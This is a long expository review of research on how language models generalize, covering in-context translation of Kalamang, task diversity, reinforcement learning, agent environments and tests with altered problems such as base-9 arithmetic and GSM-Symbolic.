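| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
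|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word in the sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The whole book, a separate word list and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's example sentences, the same word list and the same 400 sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |

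The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, yet they produced most of the improvement in translation. For translation into Kalamang, a few well-chosen examples worked better than the whole book. The explanations alone doubled the score, but this may be because they mention many Kalamang words. Aycock and colleagues found that scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, whatever else was in it.

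The model could make some use of grammar in other tasks. When it had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled one, adding a long list of the grammatical features of Kalamang and English to the examples improved its accuracy by up to 3 percentage points. The book's explanations did not improve its accuracy. The book is written for linguists, not for people who want to learn Kalamang, so it may also be a poor test of whether a model can learn from teaching.

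Aycock and colleagues also compared prompting with training. A small translation model trained for about an hour on the book's example sentences scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, while Gemini scored 26.6 with the same sentences in its prompt. Gemini did better when translating into English, with 33.1 against 28.6. Training Gemini itself on the sentences gave worse results than either, so changing a model's weights isn't always better than putting the material in its prompt.

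In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models to make better use of such material. They gave the models dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for a range of rare languages, and rewarded translations close to the correct ones. They then tested the models on Kalamang and four other languages left out of this training. The average score of a model with 4 billion weights rose from 18 to 27 on a similar scale from 0 to 100. Without the material in the prompt, the trained model scored only 12, so it had not simply memorized the languages.

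Šnajdr and colleagues also trained versions of the model that each lacked one part of the material. The score for translation into Kalamang was 34.6 with all the material, 33.2 without grammar passages, 27.3 without example sentences and 26.3 without the dictionary. At least for small models, grammar still contributed the least two years after the study by Aycock and colleagues. *Reasoning over Grammar*, a 2026 study of step-by-step translation, suggests that models may need a procedure for applying rules as well as the rules themselves in the prompt.

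The absolute scores are hard to interpret. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) points out that few native speakers are available to judge translations, so researchers have to count overlapping strings of letters and compare models with non-native speakers. The paper uses formal grammars instead. The other languages in the study by Šnajdr and colleagues are also not as unfamiliar as Kalamang. Guarani, for example, has some text on the web, so the model's pretraining data may have included it.

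### What remains when the context ends

A model that has just translated Kalamang with the help of a book can't do so in the next conversation unless someone supplies the book again. As Lin points out, a system can also keep information in outside storage, such as a file of notes. The notes last between conversations, but the software has to find the right ones and put them back into the context window, and the model has to interpret them each time as if someone else had written them.

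Researchers have used Kalamang to test more lasting alternatives. *Cartridges* (2025) prepares a compact representation of a long document in advance, so that a model can load it instead of processing the whole text again. *SIEVE* (2026) tries to store knowledge from a text in the model's weights, using a 50,000-token portion of the grammar and about 375 translated sentences.

Continual learning means repeatedly training new abilities into a model's weights without losing earlier ones. It is difficult because many abilities share the same weights. Take a model with only two weights, a and b, which computes a × x + b × y. Both weights are 1, so for the input (1, 1) it correctly returns 2. Suppose the model is then trained to return 3 for (1, 0). Training on this example alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because y is 0. The model now returns 4 for (1, 1), which is wrong. Setting a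 to 3 and b to −1 would satisfy both examples, and the model can reach these values if the old example is included in the training, a method called rehearsal.

Real models show the same problem on a larger scale. Šnajdr and colleagues trained another copy of their model to imitate correct translations, instead of rewarding it for good ones. This copy did better than the rewarded model on the languages it had practiced. But on the five languages outside its training, its average score fell from 18 to 9, even with a dictionary and examples in the prompt. The researchers suggest that learning particular languages had weakened its ability to learn other languages from context.

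Rehearsing old exercises during retraining helps preserve a skill, but it doesn't ensure that what is newly learned will carry over to other combinations. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the study of digit operations, retraining a skill to work with another could damage the original skill, and including some of the original exercises reduced the damage. In one set of experiments with rehearsal, the retrained skills reached 90% accuracy in the combinations used in retraining, but only 10% when they followed an operation they had not been trained with.

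## Does more varied training data produce general ability?

A model trained on a thousand tasks can learn a separate skill for each, or a single procedure that also works on other tasks. These outcomes are easiest to tell apart in small models trained from scratch, because researchers know every task in the training data.

### How many tasks does it take?

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on simple arithmetic tasks. Each task has eight hidden coefficients. An example has eight input numbers and an output, which is the sum of each input times its coefficient, plus random noise. The model sees a sequence of up to 16 examples from one task and has to predict each output from its inputs and the earlier examples. The researchers varied the number of tasks in training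 but kept the total number of sequences the same.

They compared the model's predictions with those of two formulas:

- Task averaging assumes that the training tasks are the only ones that exist. It averages their coefficients, giving each task a weight proportional to exp(−S / 2σ²). S is the sum of the squared errors that the task's coefficients make on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25.
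- Ridge regression works out the coefficients from the examples alone and shrinks them slightly toward zero to allow for noise. With a single coefficient, its estimate is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²), where x is the input and y is the output.

Suppose there is one coefficient, and training contained only the tasks "output = input" and "output = −input". The prompt contains two examples in which inputs of 1 and 2 have outputs of 2 and 4, so the right output for an input of 3 is 6. Task averaging puts almost all its weight on "output = input" and predicts 3. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 10 / 5.25, or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7.

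With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like task averaging and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved toward ridge regression. Extra training on the same tasks made the model more like task averaging below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, the model solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

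This is surprising because task averaging would have achieved a lower loss on the training tasks. The model may have stored those tasks only approximately, which would help it with similar ones. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the stored tasks in the averaging formula by the amount that gave the best results, and the transformer still did better than the formula.

The threshold rose slowly as tasks became more complicated, reaching roughly 32,768 tasks for 16 coefficients and 65,536 for 32, even though the range of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller transformer reached its threshold earlier, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Larger models may therefore need more variety before they stop relying on remembered tasks, although widening the larger transformer made no further difference.

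All the new tasks in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task had ten coefficients, which they treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space, and they trained models only on tasks within a certain angle of a fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120°, models did well only on tasks within it, but above 120° they did about equally well in every direction. With noisy outputs, the change came at about 135°.

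In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of any given one, even though 120° is only two-thirds of the maximum angle of 180°. About 99% lie within 135°, so full generality appeared only when training had covered nearly all the directions. Weaker transfer appeared with much narrower training. From 45°, which covers less than 1% of the directions, models did better on distant tasks than they could have by choosing the closest task in the training region.

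When a prompt contained only a few examples, models with a narrow training region beat ordinary least squares, a standard general method, on tasks inside that region. A specialized model needs fewer examples because its training has already narrowed the range of likely tasks.

### Learning to learn

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change with images. They turned MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into thousands of tasks by mixing the pixel values in a different random way for each task and shuffling the labels. The model saw labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

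When trained on few tasks, the model memorized them, and its accuracy did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing. Once there were at least 8,192 training tasks and the model was large enough, its accuracy also improved with more examples on tasks it had not been trained on.

A model trained only on digit tasks could also learn to classify other kinds of images. After seeing 99 labelled pictures of clothing, it classified the next one correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a network trained on the same pictures by standard gradient descent and 10% for guessing. On small color photos, it was correct only 19% of the time, so 99 examples were not enough for these harder images.

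The thousands of tasks all came from applying one procedure to one collection of digits. This kind of variety is easy to produce, and it worked because the model could no longer rely on a fixed link between a pattern of pixels and a label.

### Taking away the shortcuts

The number of tasks matters less if some cue gives away the answer. Li and Webb tested this with the ABA and ABB word patterns described earlier. Their models received one finished example, such as "cup hat cup", then two new words, and had to choose the word that completed the pattern. They varied the number of different words in training and measured whether the model relied on an abstract mark for the role A or B.

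They replaced the internal activity marking one role with the activity for the other, much as Yang and colleagues had, then checked whether the model's answer switched to the other pattern. It switched in 0% of trials for models trained on 50 words, 5% for 100 words and nearly 100% for 500 words or more. Models trained on 100 words but with ten patterns instead of two switched answers in 95% of trials.

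Li and Webb then introduced a shortcut. In the most extreme version, half the words appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. If "cup" is always an A, a model can identify the pattern as ABA from "cup" in third place, without comparing any words. These models still scored close to 100% on ordinary tests, but the share of answers that switched fell from 98% to almost zero.

At test time, the researchers reversed the associations, so that words the model had seen only as A in training now appeared as B. Models trained on 100 words failed when the shortcut had always worked in training. Models with larger vocabularies got the answers right at every level of bias, probably because a larger vocabulary makes it harder to learn a separate association for each word, while comparing two words works the same way whatever the words are.

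More training could partly replace variety. Models trained on 50 or 100 words developed the abstract marks when training continued long after they had become accurate. The type of network mattered less than the data. Even a plain network without attention heads formed the marks, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy. Both were trained on an extremely simple task, so this doesn't show that they would learn language equally well.

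### Outside the families seen in training

A procedure that works for one family of tasks may be useless for another. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer on straight lines and cosine waves. Given a few points from a new line or a new wave, it predicted the rest well. When the points came from a line and a wave added together, its predictions were reasonable if either the line or the wave dominated, but erratic if both contributed substantially.

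The model also failed on waves with extreme frequencies. The average frequency in training was 1, and fewer than one in ten million training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled moderately rare frequencies but failed as they became more extreme.

This is compatible with the threshold found by Raventós and colleagues. Ridge regression solves every task in their experiment, so a model that learns it has a method for the whole family. In the experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the model could solve every training task by choosing between "line" and "wave", so nothing in the training encouraged it to add functions together. The training also included only two families, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen with hundreds of families and some of their sums. The Llama model got better at combining unfamiliar writing skills after it practiced combining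 others, which suggests that such training could help.

### Names need examples, procedures can be shared

No general procedure can replace some kinds of knowledge. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly things such as animals and objects, occurred in collections of captioned images. They then tested 34 models that match images with text or generate images from text. For models that classify images, accuracy on a concept followed a simple relationship:

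accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images that show the concept)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and test. If b is 10 percentage points and a model has 40% accuracy on a concept with 100 images, it needs 1,000 images to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 70%. Most concepts don't have that many images, and more than two-thirds were extremely rare compared with the size of the collections.

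Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data contains near copies of the test images. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but it still rose with how often a concept appeared in the training data. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on a standard image test. The gap was narrower for larger models. Frequency may not explain the whole difference, because some rare things may also be harder to recognize, such as a small brown snake that resembles many others.

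Names are arbitrary, so studying other snakes won't reveal that one is called a wormsnake. Arithmetic is different because one method works for many numbers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions.

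The exact way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the probability of the answer changes. Retraining millions of times is impractical, so Ruis and colleagues used a mathematical approximation. In a separate check on a small set of training data, removing the documents with the highest estimated influence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

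| Answer found among a question's 500 most influential documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7% | 0% |

The answers to many steps of the mathematical questions appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence. The influential documents often showed a method. For questions about the slope of a line, documents that explained the calculation in code or formulas were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers.

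That shared influence was mostly limited to problems of the same type. A document's influence on slope questions was a poor predictor of its influence on linear equations. The models seem to have learned several methods, each more general than a list of answers but still limited to one kind of calculation. The study also sampled only a small part of the training data, so it may have missed the most influential documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant.

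Computer code had an unusually strong influence on answers to the mathematical questions, which suggests that some data may help models learn methods useful in several subjects. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tried to apply this idea by briefly training models on abstract, rule-generated data before ordinary text. This early training improved the models' later learning from language, code and mathematics.

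### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. But a higher score can mean either that a model has learned something new or that it does more reliably what it could already do sometimes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by giving models many attempts at each problem. A problem counts as solved at "pass@k" if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

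Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because when the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had solved, they found at least one solution with valid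 reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions extended the range of problems it could solve.

Replies to this view mostly concern what the training contains. Yuan and colleagues' finding that models can learn to combine skills is evidence against it, although *Select and Improve* found that they did so only after some practice on two-part problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if the problems follow a planned order, or curriculum.

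A curriculum could plausibly make a difference because a model that never solves a problem never receives a reward for it. Training on easier problems first can raise its success rate on a hard one from zero to a few percent, and rewards can then raise it further. Yue and colleagues' result may therefore reflect a limit of the training methods of early 2025. They suggested longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps as ways to overcome it.

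### Do the gains reach other subjects?

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in others. One model trained on programming gained 30 points in that subject and lost 23 elsewhere.

These 18 models came from different developers who used different methods, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model in the same way, each on 40,000 problems from a single area. Training on mathematics improved programming, and vice versa. Neither helped much with law, finance or medicine, which require interpreting documents and weighing incomplete information. Training on a mixture of such subjects did improve mathematics and programming. How far a gain spreads seems to depend on whether the other subject requires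 similar reasoning.

The pattern was similar for agents. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one of five simulated environments and tested them in all five. These are the scores out of 100 for a model with 7 billion weights:

| Training environment | Score there before training | Score there after training | Average change in the other four |
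|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

The largest gains outside the training environment had clear explanations. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to depend on the list.

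When the researchers trained a model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft and kept almost all of its ability in WebShop. Training in all five environments, one after another, worked about as well as mixing them. A model can therefore become broader by learning new skills without losing many of the old ones. Its success in environments it hasn't trained in is less predictable. For example, training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than training in the opposite order.

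Later projects used more than five environments. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Scores on a separate tool-use test rose with each increase for all three sizes of model. The step from 50 to 75 helped more than the step from 75 to 85, which the paper describes as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain from the second even if each new environment were equally useful.

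*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four kinds of exercise. The artificial problems produced better results on mathematics tests, although neither set was aimed at mathematics. Variety is a plausible reason, but the sets also differed in how people or models wrote the problems.

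### When variety yields a procedure

Varied training data produces a general procedure when the tasks share a method and are hard to memorize separately. The variety also has to remove cues that happen to predict the answer, and training has to last long enough for the model to move past its first solution. If the tasks have little in common, as in learning the names of animals, or if a shortcut works throughout training, more data mostly adds separate skills and facts.

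Training also has to vary whatever will be different later. An agent that learns to buy 10,000 products on one website may do well with a new product there but fail on a site where the checkout button is somewhere else. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under the same rules from adding environments with different rules, and argues that only the latter trains an agent to adapt when the rules change.

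By this reasoning, a hundred websites with a hundred products each would be better practice for an unfamiliar website than one site with 10,000 products. But they might not help with a task that involves no website. Data can therefore be "more varied" in several ways, and the benefit depends on which kind of variety the next task requires.

Most of these experiments used small models, and the results may not carry over directly to the largest ones. A large model can memorize more tasks, which may delay the switch to a general method, but its training also contains far more tasks. Developers could test whether large models gain general ability by training two otherwise identical models, one with all their environments and one without any that involve, say, spreadsheets. If the second model learned to use a spreadsheet from a handful of examples, its other training would have given it ability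 that extends beyond the tasks it was trained on.

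## Do models fail when a familiar problem is made unfamiliar?

A model that has learned a general method of addition should still be able to add when the notation changes, while a model that has learned only the usual version should score lower. Researchers test this by taking a problem that models solve well, keeping its logic, changing either a convention (such as the number base) or surface details (such as names and quantities), and comparing scores on the two versions. The test works even when a developer keeps its training data secret, because researchers only need to know that one version is much more common than the other.

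A model may score lower on an altered problem because the problem is unfamiliar, because the altered version is harder or ambiguous, or because the model misunderstood the instructions. Most disputes about these studies are over which of these causes lowered the score.

### Changing a convention

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered 11 tasks and tested four models of that year. These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

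| Task | Usual version | Altered version | Usual score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Predicting what a program returns | List positions start at 0 | List positions start at 1 | 74% | 25% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises mostly fit common sense | Premises contradict it | 99% | 83% |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | Normal compass directions | North and south swapped | 98% | 71% |
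| Fingering guitar chords | Standard tuning | Lowest string tuned down | 43% | 26% |

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood each change. For base 9, which has no digit 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its drop in addition accuracy.

Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern well either. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, both common in computing, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, even though those two are closer to ordinary base 10. Wu and colleagues still accept that no altered task is exactly as hard as the original. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average.

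The model still had some ability in the unfamiliar bases. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its score rose to 88% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Even without examples, it did better than chance on most altered tasks, and models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do well on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can occur together.

"Reciting" may mean repeating a practiced procedure rather than remembering answers. GPT-4 got 83% of four-digit sums right in base 10 and 15% in base 9. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the model is unlikely to have memorized most of the base-10 sums. It had probably practiced a procedure that includes carrying at ten, and could not reliably change it to carry at nine.

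### One altered sum in full

In base 9, 58 + 67 = 136. The right-hand digits add up to fifteen, which is one nine and six ones, so the solver writes 6 and carries 1. The left-hand digits and the carried 1 add up to twelve, which is one nine and three, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1 again. In base 10, the two numbers are 53 and 61, and their sum is 114, which equals 1 × 81 + 3 × 9 + 6.

Wrong answers can give some indication of what happened:

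| Answer | How a solver could get it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | Carrying at ten in both columns | Recall of the familiar version |
| 114 | Converting to base 10, adding, and forgetting to convert back | An unfinished but sound method |
| 137 | Taking 8 + 7 to be sixteen | An ordinary slip |
| 126 | Forgetting the first carry, or carrying at ten in the left column only | Unclear |

A slip could produce 126 as easily as a return to base 10 could, so one answer may not show which happened, and a large set of answers is more informative. If the model falls back on base 10, its errors should often match the base-10 answer, even in easy sums with a single carry. If the difficulty of the sums is the cause, its errors should be more scattered and should become more common as the number of carries grows. It should also make similar errors in base-10 sums that are long enough to be equally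 hard. The test has to leave out sums such as 23 + 14, which is 37 in both bases, because a model that ignored the instructions would still get them right.

### Common tasks and likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict web text should do better when a task is common on the web and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. They expected this to hold even for tasks with one correct answer, where the answer's probability ought not to matter.

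A shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, is a good test because its versions are almost equally difficult. A person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 should have little trouble with a shift of 2. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide text. McCoy and colleagues found that these three were the most common shifts in a large collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

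Many of the mistakes were fluent English sentences. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which the letters did not support.

The effect of an answer's likelihood was clearest when McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher the same and changed the sentence. With each letter shifted by 13 places, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but 13% of sentences whose words had been replaced and shuffled. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

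For example, suppose the correct word is "jungle", and the model's imperfect decoding favors it over "bridge" by 20 to 1, but "bridge" is 100 times as likely as "jungle" at that point in ordinary text. Multiplying the odds gives 5 to 1 in favor of "bridge", the wrong word. The same weighting helps a model read text with typos, where the likelier word is usually the intended one.

Other tasks show that a low score on an altered version can have different causes. Pig Latin is a code that adds an ending such as "-ay" to English words. When GPT-4 had to use the rarer ending "-yay" for words that start with a vowel, it wrote "inay" instead of "inyay", reverting to a more common version.

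GPT-4 made a different kind of mistake when it had to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. It answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The familiar formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32, would have given 622.4, so this looks more like an arithmetic error. GPT-4 got 33% of the Fahrenheit problems right and none of the altered ones, perhaps because web pages often give the same temperature in both units and so contain the answers to the Fahrenheit problems. If so, memory improved its score on the familiar problems but didn't cause its errors on the altered ones.

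In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. GPT-4 had correctly joined the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time and the second letters 3% of the time, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. A gap in accuracy reappeared when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order.

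On the cipher, o1-preview still did better when the answer was a likely sentence, with accuracy ranging from 92% for the likeliest sentences to 47% for the least likely. It scored far above GPT-4 at both ends, but its gap was wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. Training a model to reason had helped it follow unusual instructions more than it had helped it produce unusual text.

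### Altered analogies and human performance

The interpretation of these results depends on whether people would also do worse on altered problems. Wu and colleagues did not test any people, but they expected that people might do worse under time pressure and could adapt given enough time to think.

In a 2024 study, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and three GPT models on analogies between strings of letters. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", then "i j k l" should change to "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell kept this logic but shuffled the alphabet, so the solver had to look up which letter came next. People continued to do well, but the models' scores fell sharply.

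Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who had used the ordinary alphabet in their earlier work, replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which was hard for language models. They reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the altered problems about as well as people. If so, the model could find the analogy but had trouble with the counting.

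People sometimes struggle with altered problems too. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, players took about 11 times as long to finish a video game when its objects no longer looked like anything familiar. So a drop in a model's score is not by itself a sign that the model lacks human-like generality. The drop is stronger evidence when people solve both versions easily, as they did with the shuffled alphabet.

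### Step-by-step reasoning in models trained from scratch

Researchers can only estimate which problems are familiar to a commercial model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models from scratch on strings of letters. They used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so COLD becomes PBYQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so COLD becomes OLDC. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

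The models gave the right steps and answer every time on pairs of operations that had appeared in training. When trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, they got both right in 0.01% of cases. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make the length four.

In another test, the models were trained on only one order of the two different operations, then asked to apply them in the reverse order. They got every final answer right and every intermediate step wrong, because they applied the operations in the order they had been trained on. Both orders give the same result (COLD becomes BYQP either way), so a test that marked only the final answers would have given the models full marks even though they had not followed the new instruction.

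Zhao and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their models were small, but size made little difference between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. They saw similar trends when they trained two existing models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, on the same kind of strings.

The lack of variety in training is a better objection. With only two operations and three pairs to learn, a model can get a perfect score by learning each pair separately. In the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, models needed thousands of tasks before they switched to a general method. The failure was also easy to repair. The models could generally handle the missing kind of problem after further training in which it made up about 15 of every 100,000 examples.

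Zhao and colleagues also derive an upper limit on a model's error. Like the limit by Ben-David and colleagues, it is compatible with a model failing on unfamiliar data but does not imply that it will. The experiments show that a model can write plausible steps without having a general method, but they can't show whether a model trained on millions of varied problems has one.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

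The best-known test of this kind on ordinary problems is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template that could produce new versions. They made 50 versions of each question with different names and numbers. In other sets, they added conditions that made the problem longer, or a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. These are the scores of four of the 25 models, in percent:

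| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The third column of scores is weak evidence about familiarity, because extra conditions make a problem harder for anyone. New names and numbers should add less difficulty, so they are a better test, but they made no difference for GPT-4o even in 2024.

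Many smaller models scored lower with new names and numbers, but statisticians disputed what this meant. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) points out that a model can choose the right operations and still make an arithmetic mistake, as people do. In the paper's example template, the total number of toys is between 100 and 500, compared with 62 in the original question. The paper estimates that the small model Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 82% of the time with the template's numbers and 87% with numbers closer to the original. That difference is nearly as large as the model's actual drop of 5.9 points, although the estimate comes from a single template.

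In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who understands a simple question should answer it correctly whatever names it uses. They found that Gemma 2 9B sometimes answered a question correctly but failed when the names were changed. But they acknowledged that the overall drops were not significant under their critics' statistical assumptions.

A larger re-evaluation supports much of the criticism. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and allowed for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions did contain larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect for four of the eight. The researchers also varied the format of the worked examples in the prompt and found different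 weaknesses in different models, such as poor arithmetic or trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. Only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, seemed to depend mainly on learned patterns.

A result that is not significant does not prove that a model was unaffected, since a test based on 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. Nor does it settle the question that 21 of the 25 models scored noticeably higher on the originals, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If those questions happened to have easier numbers, most of the models would have dropped together.

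Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant clauses, which had caused much larger drops. In one problem with such a clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether such clauses are really irrelevant. Apple had not released its set, so the study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 945 questions. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on them, and the drops were close to those of 2024. But many of the clauses could reasonably change the answer. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets later turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the 117 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 had classified as irrelevant,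 the drops shrank to between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically significant.

With 117 questions, the study could have missed a small effect, but not a 30-point one. Its filter is more questionable, because a model chose the questions and may have removed clauses that confuse models but not people. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, kept about three times as many questions, and the drops were still not significant.

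The drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, which had lost 32 points in 2024, so ambiguous questions probably caused much of the original result. They don't explain all of it. In one of Apple's examples, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies at stated prices, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid the year before.

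Irrelevant clauses therefore no longer cause a large drop in scores, at least for strong models and clearly worded questions. Unfamiliar text still has smaller effects, such as the drop in exam scores when Suresh and colleagues added typos. The base 9 and shuffled-alphabet scores come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they are poor evidence about current ones.

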